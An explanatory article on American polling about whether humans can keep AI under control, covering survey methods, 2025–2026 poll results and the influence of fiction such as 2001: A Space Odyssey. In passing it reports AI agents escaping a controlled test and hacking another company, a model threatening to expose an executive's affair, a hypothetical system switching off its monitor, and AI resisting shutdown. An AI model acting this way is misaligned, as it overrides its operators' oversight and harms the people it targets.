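# Public opinion on whether AI can be controlled, and the influence of fiction such as 2001: A Space Odyssey

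## What control of AI means and how opinion about it is measured

Public opinion on the control of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field believe, fear and want regarding human authority over AI systems. Polling organisations now ask about it regularly, with questions ranging from whether AI might threaten human survival to whether governments should keep it under human control. Fiction is relevant because few people have seen an AI system escape its operators outside it. Novelists, playwrights and film-makers told that story long before anyone could build such a system, and people who answer polls often have a film in mind, such as Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

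### Controllability and its neighbours

Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and switch off an AI system, including one more capable than they are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the guidance that accompanies its AI Act, similarly describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

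Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction does not qualify, because its operators can still change it or turn it off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to restrain it, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have a real say. Film-makers have mostly preferred the active kind, which is easier to show on screen.

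In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject often don't define control, and so don't explain what people would be losing. They define it broadly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees and can differ between the people involved. For example, a company that can shut down its AI system at any moment has control of it, but a city that has come to run its hospitals on the same system may not.

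Definitions of control also differ on how literally a system should take its orders, such as when a passenger tells a driverless car to "stop". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows four types of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

- Under explicit control the car obeys to the letter and halts in the middle of the motorway.
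- Under implicit control it applies common sense and pulls over where that is safe.
- Under intention-based control it works out that the passenger feels ill and looks for a rest area.
- Under delegated control it acts on what it believes the passenger would approve of, without waiting for an order at all.

A self-driving car that obeys commands literally is dangerous, but the more it decides for itself, the harder its behaviour is to predict. Two people who both say that "humans can control AI" may therefore have quite different kinds of control in mind.

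Controllability is narrower than safety. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. A system can be perfectly controllable and still unsafe, since a fraudster may use it successfully. Such misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool rather than by an AI system acting on its own, requires a good deal of control over the system.

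Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, is also distinct from loss of control, though it is one of the main ways loss of control could happen. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that reliably pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that developers might also keep a misaligned system under control with enough safety measures. A person can therefore consistently believe that AI systems will sometimes have the wrong aims and that people will manage to contain them.

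Government regulation sets rules for the people and companies that build or use AI, and many of those rules, such as those on privacy or copyright, have nothing to do with whether anyone can switch a system off. Legislators can require an off switch, but engineers have to make it work. In everyday speech, "controlling AI" covers both regulation and the technical ability to stop a system, and pollsters sometimes combine the two in one question. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press on an autumn 2026 poll in which respondents rated how important it was for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. An answer of "extremely important" shows that the respondent wants AI kept under human control and wants the government to ensure it, but not whether they think this is possible.

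### Believing, worrying and wanting

Opinion about control of AI includes three attitudes that are easy to confuse. Believing that people can control AI is a judgement about the world, which may be true or false. Worrying that they will fail combines a judgement of how likely failure is with a sense of how bad it would be. Householders who think a fire is very unlikely still worry about one and buy insurance. Wanting people to stay in control is a preference that someone can hold however likely they think failure is.

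One person can hold all three views. A nurse might believe that engineers can build a hospital system that staff can override, worry that a hurried supplier will leave the override out, and want a law requiring it. If a pollster asks only about the worry, the nurse will seem pessimistic about the technology, when the doubt is about the supplier.

Pollsters ask about these attitudes separately, though headlines tend to merge them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers worry about AI as a potential threat to human survival and separately reports concern about people using AI to harm others. The survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* comes closer to measuring whether people want human control. Its respondents prefer humans to make consequential decisions, even as more of them use AI tools. Neither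 finding shows how many people think that control is achievable.

### How a poll works

A pollster questions a sample, usually one or two thousand people, and infers from it what a whole population thinks. PBS's *how to read the polls in 2020* uses the traditional comparison with a cook who judges a pot of soup from a spoonful. This works only if the soup has been stirred first, and the polling equivalent of stirring is random selection.

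In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the American pollster draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list and invites one randomly chosen adult from each household to join a panel of about 10,000 people. An American adult's chance of being in a typical Pew survey is about 1 in 26,000. People without internet access can answer by telephone. The method misses some groups, such as prisoners, and many of the people Pew invites never reply, but nobody can volunteer for the panel.

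An opt-in sample consists of volunteers. Survey companies find them through online advertisements, social media and email lists, and usually pay them a small reward for each completed questionnaire. This is much cheaper, and for some purposes, such as election polling, the results can be about as good. But the reward attracts people who click through without reading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test in which Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about things that almost certainly none of them had done, and one in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

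False answers of this sort distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If a tenth of a sample says yes to everything, an opinion that 3% of honest respondents hold will show up as about 13%, while one that 70% hold will show up as 73%. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* examines a case where something like this probably happened. An opt-in poll in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample a month later, 3% agreed. An opt-in poll is therefore a reasonable guide to a widespread worry about AI but a poor guide to a fringe belief about it.

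No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If college graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of the population, each graduate's answer gets a weight of two-thirds and everyone else's gets a weight of one and a third. Pollsters usually weight by several characteristics, such as age, sex, race, education and past vote. But weighting corrects only for what the pollster has measured. If people who find AI fascinating are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and their age and education are typical, they will still be overrepresented after weighting.

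The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample; Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate it as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people interviewed, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the customary 95% level of confidence. With an even split and 1,067 people the result is 3 percentage points. If a pollster ran that survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

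The published margin of error applies to the whole sample. A group that makes up 15% of those 1,067 people has only about 160 members, and its margin is 8 points. Comparisons are also less certain than single figures. When two polls each have a margin of 3 points, a share has to move by more than 4 points between them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Weighting widens the margin further. The formula accounts only for chance, not for leading questions or dishonest answers. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* covers most of these points.

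The margin of error is less well founded for opt-in polls and is best read as a minimum, because nobody knows what chance each volunteer had of taking part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's rules, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), allow a pollster who uses such a sample to give a figure for precision only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it. Readers will see the figures without that account. For example, the note under CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* gives a margin of 2.2 points for 2,500 adults interviewed in March 2026, and Pew Research Center has listed CBS News among the organisations that poll on opt-in panels.

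### Stories and opinion

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a kind of story changes what audiences believe about the world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in the 1970s with television in mind. Their best-known claim was that people who watch a lot of television, where violent crime is common, come to think real life is more dangerous than it is. Later researchers narrowed the theory to particular genres, which makes it possible to ask whether regular viewers of science fiction see technology differently from other people. The theory is hard to test because the effects it describes build up over years, and heavy viewers may have held different views before they started watching.

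Framing can work within a single news item. A frame is a story line, such as "progress" or "Pandora's box", that conveys what an issue is about. Suppose a laboratory reports that one of its AI systems has switched off a monitoring program. A journalist can present this as a step towards machines nobody can stop, as corporate carelessness, or as a fault that testers caught in time. The facts are the same in each version, but readers will form different ideas of who is to blame and what should happen next. Researchers can test for framing by giving randomly chosen groups different versions and comparing their answers. A film title in a headline can act as a frame even for readers who have never seen the film.

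A few works come up often. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student brings a creature to life, abandons it and suffers its revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", ends with factory-made workers killing nearly all of humanity. Isaac Asimov's robot stories, published from 1940, are about machines with built-in laws of obedience and the odd results those laws produce. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns against the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer and cannot get them back. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network sets out to exterminate people, and in *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won and keep humanity in a simulated world. The robot in *Ex Machina* (2014) escapes by manipulating the man who has come to test her.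 A film scholar who examined more than 50 films about AI wrote in The Conversation (2024) that the fear in them was "remarkably consistent" from the 1950s onwards, although the setting moved from the cold war to the space race and then to the internet.

People agree much less about how such stories affect those who know them. One view is that the stories mislead the public by teaching people to expect malevolent machines and overlook the ways AI actually does harm. Another is that they describe a real problem, which researchers had identified by argument and have since begun to study in experiments. A third is that they supply images rather than beliefs, so people refer to HAL or the Terminator to express a worry they have for other reasons.

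## What recent American polls find about control of AI

When American pollsters asked about the control of AI in 2025 and 2026, they often asked how worried people were and how important they thought human control was. They occasionally asked whether people feared misuse more than AI acting alone, and almost never asked whether people thought humans could keep control at all.

Many of the figures come from September 2026, when people who build AI systems were publicly warning about them. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that, before one of the polls, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company. A researcher at Anthropic also resigned over the danger that AI could come to threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist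 there, put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) adds that the heads of both companies had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies asking for a slowdown and more oversight.

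The warnings don't seem to have changed general opinion of AI much. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. This rise, described in the headline as a new high, could easily be chance, since the margin of error is 3 points. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, much the same as in March. Answers about human survival may have been more sensitive to the news, since the warnings were about survival.

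### How worried people are

A Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may be concerned even though they think the threat is remote.

Other pollsters asked about the danger itself. Public First, a London firm working for Politico, asked how great the risk was. Anadolu gives the main results of that poll, and the Russian state agency Sputnik gives the less common answers in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means that most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll for the magazine The Argument on whether extinction was likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports answers to a question about the most likely causes of extinction that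 listed AI among the options.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, as reported by Anadolu Agency and Sputnik | 2,064 adults, online; margin 2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7% |
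| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, as reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens, opt-in panel; margin 3.8 points | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26%, meteor or asteroid 22%, robots or AI 16% |

News outlets reported the Public First result differently because they grouped the answers in different ways. Anadolu's "about two-thirds" is the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Sputnik's 46% combines the "significant" and "moderate" answers. About 15% of the sample gave no opinion.

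The 17% who think destruction almost certain are harder to interpret. If the online poll's respondents were volunteers, careless clicking would inflate an extreme answer like this more than the moderate ones. When YouGov gave its respondents a list, 3% picked a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, which gives a rough idea of how common joke and careless answers are. Such answers wouldn't explain the whole 17%, but they could explain some of it.

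YouGov's 16% is low partly because respondents could choose only three causes. Someone who feared AI, but feared nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more, would not have been counted. The figure is therefore better evidence of how AI ranked among other dangers than of how many people considered it dangerous. It also predates the warnings of September 2026 by a year.

Few people treat the danger as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Jain's title attributes this to not caring. Voters may instead reserve their two choices for problems they think a government can fix, or that are costing them money now.

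None of these questions mentions loss of control. An AI system could threaten human survival because nobody can stop it, or because a terrorist has used it to design a virus, and a respondent with either in mind would give the same answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, is closer to the subject. It reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That worry still covers more than loss of control, since operators may be able to stop a system that has acted on its own. Questions about general mood are even less specific to control. In June, for example, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

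### How important people think control is

Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is the best-sampled poll to mention human control directly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

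Respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, so comparing the aims is more informative than the 8 in 10 figure. Protecting the workforce scored about as high as human control. About half of respondents gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, the two aims that opponents of regulation most often cite.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that polls Americans on AI in order to inform policymakers, asked about more specific measures. Its report, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), covers 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, who answered on 10 and 11 June 2026. The margin of error is 4.2 points. Respondents agreed or disagreed with three statements about control:

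- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch: 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure.
- Loss of control is a serious danger as AI becomes more capable, and Congress should see that somebody deals with it: 84% agreed, 7% disagreed and 9% were not sure.
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control: 82% agreed, 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure.

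Majorities this large would remain even if many respondents answered carelessly, but it is less clear what they were agreeing to. The statement about Congress contains two claims, and a voter who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in Congress looking into it might well agree. The off-switch statement doesn't specify the kind of switch, so one respondent may imagine pulling a plug while another imagines a licensing scheme for chips. The AI Policy Institute itself distinguishes three ways of stopping a system: restricting access to the specialised chips it needs, cutting off or limiting the use of the model, and shutting down the power or network of a data centre.

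The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a larger survey in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the results from 2,000 adults, whom the firm reached by text message and through a panel between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a description of systems that far outperform the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They also read that such systems had enormous potential benefits and "extreme risks", and that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to be fast.

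After reading the institute's description, 64% said that companies should either never develop superhuman AI or do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. That 64% is made up of 30% who chose "never" and about 34% who would accept it once somebody had confirmed control. Only 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The institute had a stake in the outcome, and its description probably made the risks more vivid, though it also gave the case for development.

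### What people would give up for it

Even a popular aim may lose support when it has a drawback. The drawback pollsters have mostly asked about is slower AI development, and people seem willing to accept it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

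Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four answers about what American AI companies should do. Of its respondents, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, 47% chose to slow down, and the other 23% chose one of the two remaining answers or had no opinion. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Public First offered only two options, pausing because AI is already good enough or continuing for the sake of the benefits. The pause was chosen by 48% and continued development by 31%.

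The AI Policy Institute tested the same thing more systematically by pairing three policies against one another.

- Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.
- They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The standards in these pairings included safeguards to keep AI from evading human control. Most voters who accept a ban when the only alternative is no rules therefore seem to prefer rules to a ban.

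Fewer Americans favor AI safety when the question says it could mean falling behind other countries. Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, and 73% chose safe and responsible development, while 23% chose keeping a lead over other countries. Public First asked whether it would be acceptable for the country to fall behind for the sake of safer systems. According to Sputnik, 43% said yes, while 37% would accept the risks to stay ahead. Both pollsters interviewed American adults online in the same week. The most likely reason for the difference is that Reuters/Ipsos asked people to rank two good things, while Public First asked them to accept a loss.

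### Misuse or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Use by humans was the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion. The poll came a few weeks after news of agents breaking out of a test, which might have been expected to raise concern about autonomous AI.

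Although 73% of the sample were concerned about human survival, only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater danger in this question. At least 40% were therefore concerned about survival without considering agents the greater danger. Some of them may have been thinking of misuse when they answered the survival question, and others may fear both but fear people more. Quinnipiac's computer scientist Brian O'Neill commented that Americans are "much more worried" about AI in human hands, but a forced choice shows only which worry is larger, not by how much.

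When people rate dangers one at a time, they rate them almost equally. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66% called the possibility of AI systems becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. The figures for human extinction were the same. Almost as many (65%) saw a good reason in the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology, which is a danger from people. Respondents who distrust the whole enterprise can call every danger a good reason, and many evidently did.

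Some poll questions combine the danger of people misusing AI with the danger of AI acting on its own. In September 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress commissioned a survey in which 2,000 adults were asked whether "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years. The question gave as examples the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure. The word "used" and the weapons example suggest human misuse, but blackmailing users sounds more like something an AI system would do on its own, so the 63% can't be used as a measure of either fear alone.

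Loss of control also comes second to more ordinary worries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) reports that voters leaned towards the economy when asked to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control. The article treats the two as connected, because workers who fear for their jobs also worry about who will be in charge. That is a different sense of control, though. A worker whose employer brings in AI against their wishes has lost control over their working life, but the employer may still have full control of the AI system.

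### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Support for control of AI hardly differs by party. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart on waiting to build AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control. AP-NORC also found that most people in both parties considered human control important.

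Democrats, however, are more worried than Republicans and more likely to favor slowing AI development. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Public First found a narrower split, with 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters seeing at least a moderate risk to humanity. It also found that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported pausing development.

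The gap between liberals and conservatives is fairly new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Trump has played down such fears, but the polls can't show whether conservatives would have grown more worried without his influence or whether liberals were reacting to something that didn't worry conservatives.

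YouGov's August 2025 poll on causes of extinction appears to show the reverse, with 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picking AI. A difference that small could be chance in groups of that size. Respondents could also pick at most three causes, which may have contributed to the difference, because 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC's probability survey found more concern about the pace of development among people under 30 than among those over 60. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also a probability survey, found a similar age pattern among 1,320 adults in June and July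 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Among those under 30, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

The surveys asked different questions, and young people could be both more excited by AI and more afraid of it. But there is also reason to trust the probability surveys more, because the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, which have produced badly wrong results on young adults before, as in the poll about the Holocaust. It also surveyed likely voters, who are not typical of people in their twenties. Even so, 74% of its youngest group wanted the off switch.

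People who use AI more tend to be more optimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The survey doesn't establish whether using AI makes people more optimistic or optimists use it more. But daily users were about as likely to be worried as Americans overall in an August 2026 Rutgers survey, in which 48% of daily users and half of all Americans said they were worried about AI.

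Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI systems could already do and found that those who scored higher were more worried about losing control of AI. Among high scorers, 77% said the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 66% of middling scorers and 52% of low scorers. The test itself partly explains this link, because some items were about AI deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and anyone who believes that systems already do these things has an obvious reason to worry about control. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more relaxed, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of both daily AI users and low scorers.

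### Whether people think control is possible

None of these pollsters reports asking Americans directly whether people can keep control of AI. The Annenberg researchers asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, including household utility costs, the creative arts and competition with China, but neither human control nor survival was among them.

Bryson Gillette came closest to asking directly about control. In its test, respondents had to say whether AI could already act to prevent people from shutting it down, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. Fewer than half chose "already can", which the firm counted as the right answer. The rest did not necessarily think control was secure, since they could also say they were unsure or expected the ability to come later. Respondents who chose "already can" may still have thought people could control AI, since a system can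 resist being switched off and fail.

Answers to the other questions only partly show what people believe about control. Someone who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity can't consistently expect people both to keep control of it and to use it sensibly, but the answer doesn't show which they doubt. The 7% who saw no risk at all may trust in human control, or may think AI will never be powerful enough to need much of it.

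People might insist on an off switch because they assume that engineers can easily provide one or because they fear that nobody can, so demands for control do not show whether people think AI can be controlled. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides slightly better evidence. About a third of respondents would allow superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that people could control it, which suggests they thought such confirmation was at least conceivable. Those who answered "never" may have thought control was impossible, but they may equally have objected because of jobs, inequality or religion.

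The clearest doubts in these polls are about companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much," and 24% had some or a lot. Nearly three-quarters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People can distrust the companies and still believe that control is technically achievable, but the polls taken so far do not distinguish them from people who think control is impossible. Pollsters could do so by asking whether it is possible to keep an AI system under control once it is more capable than people and, separately, whether the companies building such systems will do it.

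## How wording, sampling, time and country change the results

The largest majorities in the American polls, such as the 8 in 10 who want the government to keep AI under human control, are so large that most flaws in polling method would not erase them. Smaller differences are less reliable, as are the few figures on whether AI can be controlled. How far to trust them depends on who was asked, what they were asked, when, and in which country.

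### How exact a good poll is

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people for the poll that produced the 8 in 10 figure. For a simple random sample of that size and an evenly split answer, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,140) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the actual margin as 2.9 points.

The difference comes from the design effect, which is the variance of a poll's estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews therefore give an estimate about as precise as 1,100 interviews with a simple random sample would.

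Most of a design effect usually comes from weighting, which makes the result depend heavily on a few people. CBS News/YouGov (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May 2026 and used weights from 0.1 to 5.0, so some respondents counted 50 times as much as others. When the weights average 1, the design effect is approximately 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. The standard deviation in that poll was 0.8, which gives a design effect of 1.64 and raises the margin of error from 2.2 points to about 2.8, close to the published 2.7.

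Some pollsters leave the design effect out of their margin of error, so a smaller published margin does not always mean a more precise poll. Bryson Gillette gives a margin of 2.2 points for its 2,000 respondents, which is the margin for a simple random sample, although the firm weighted its results. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the margin would be 3 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) publishes its design effect (1.67) and includes it in its margin.

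The wider margin makes little difference to the finding on human control, which would be about 80%, plus or minus 2 points. It matters more when comparing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, who were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. If the sample included 700 members of each party, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points between them. Chance could therefore explain a 5-point gap but is unlikely to explain one of 22 points.

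### A poll of volunteer readers

The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, did ask whether people can keep control of AI. It surveyed its readers by email and social media on 6 and 7 May 2026 and received 1,063 responses. In *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Pointer (2026) reports that 69% disagreed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems, 20% were unsure or neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 11% agreed.

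These figures describe only the people who replied. They had chosen both to follow the newspaper and to answer a survey about AI. If only 40% of the readers doubted human control, but doubters were four times as likely as other readers to reply, doubters would make up 73% of the responses.

Collecting more replies doesn't make a sample representative. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postcards from readers and other people on its mailing lists. It predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, but he won 46 of the 48 states.

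The readers' pessimism was probably sincere, though. Careless respondents tend to agree with survey statements, and here agreement would have meant confidence in human control. Of the same readers, 90% believed that profit-driven AI companies could not be relied on to put truth and safety ahead of growth, so some of the 69% may have doubted the companies' willingness to keep control more than anyone's ability to do so.

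### Warnings and reassurances

The results looked different when a broader sample was asked about present-day systems. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Respondents had just read a description of generative AI that called it a "tool", which may have encouraged agreement. Many people could also agree with the statement about today's chatbots and still fear a more capable future system.

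Some people agree with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI in the same survey. Eom and colleagues found that 70% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, while 52% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. It is reasonable to expect both, but a survey that offered only one of the statements would have recorded these people as either worried or optimistic, depending on which statement it used.

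This affects the AI Policy Institute's finding that 84% of voters call loss of control a serious danger that Congress should address. The voters probably meant what they said, but the figure would be easier to interpret if the institute had also asked them to rate a reassuring statement, such as "Engineers will be able to switch off any AI system they build."

### Does human-like language make people fear losing control?

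Critics of how journalists and companies write about AI believe that verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" give readers a false picture of the technology. If they are right, some of the fear in polls could come from the language used to describe AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computing, recruited between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

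Each participant filled in a questionnaire before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. The researchers assigned the reading at random. Some participants read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each text came in two versions with the same content but different wording. Nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. A fifth, smaller group read warnings about AI, including an account of an experiment in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

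In each questionnaire, participants rated three statements about loss of control on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The first questionnaire included the statement that advanced AI systems may become harder for humans to override. The second included the stronger statement that humans may no longer be able to turn such systems off.

Human-like language made almost no difference. Between the two questionnaires, average agreement fell by 0.52 points among people who had read the human-like versions and by 0.55 points among those who had read the plain ones. Hou and colleagues calculated that this result was about seven times more likely if the language had no effect than if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The evidence from the texts about language models alone was too weak to show whether the language had an effect.

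The second set of statements was different and, on the whole, more alarming, so fewer people would have agreed with it anyway. The fall in agreement therefore doesn't mean that the reading reassured people. The groups can still be usefully compared because they all answered the same statements. Agreement fell by about 0.7 points among people who had read about recommendation systems, 0.35 among those who had read about language models, and 0.14 among those who had read the warnings.

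The topic of the reading therefore seems to have mattered much more than the choice of verbs. Someone who has just been thinking about film suggestions may find it hard to imagine a system that nobody can turn off. Hou and colleagues did not directly test the differences between topics. They compared the warnings group only with its own earlier answers, and that comparison was inconclusive on loss of control. The warnings did clearly make people think worse of AI's effect on society, and the question about this was identical in both questionnaires.

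The participants were younger than Americans in general, leaned Democratic, and read for less than an hour. Years of exposure to human-like language could have an effect that one session does not. Still, the experiment suggests that people's answers depend on which kind of AI they have in mind. Most pollsters ask about "AI" or "advanced AI" without giving an example, so one respondent may think of a chatbot and another of a film.

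### Naming a danger and leaving people to think of it

When a survey question names a danger, the results include people who find it worrying only once reminded of it, whom an open question would miss. In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, asked people in eight countries what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". In the United States, 30% gave an answer that the researchers classed as worrying. That category included job loss, surveillance and general distrust as well as AI taking over, so the share who mentioned a takeover must have been smaller.

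When Quinnipiac named a threat to human survival in September 2026, 73% said they were concerned. The form of the question doesn't explain all of that difference, some of which reflects seven years of progress in AI and a month of alarming news. The Argument's poll avoids this problem because the same voters answered both kinds of question in the same week. Far more of them thought extinction likely than named AI as a top issue. Naming a danger shows how many people accept that it is serious, but it is a poor guide to how many have it on their minds.

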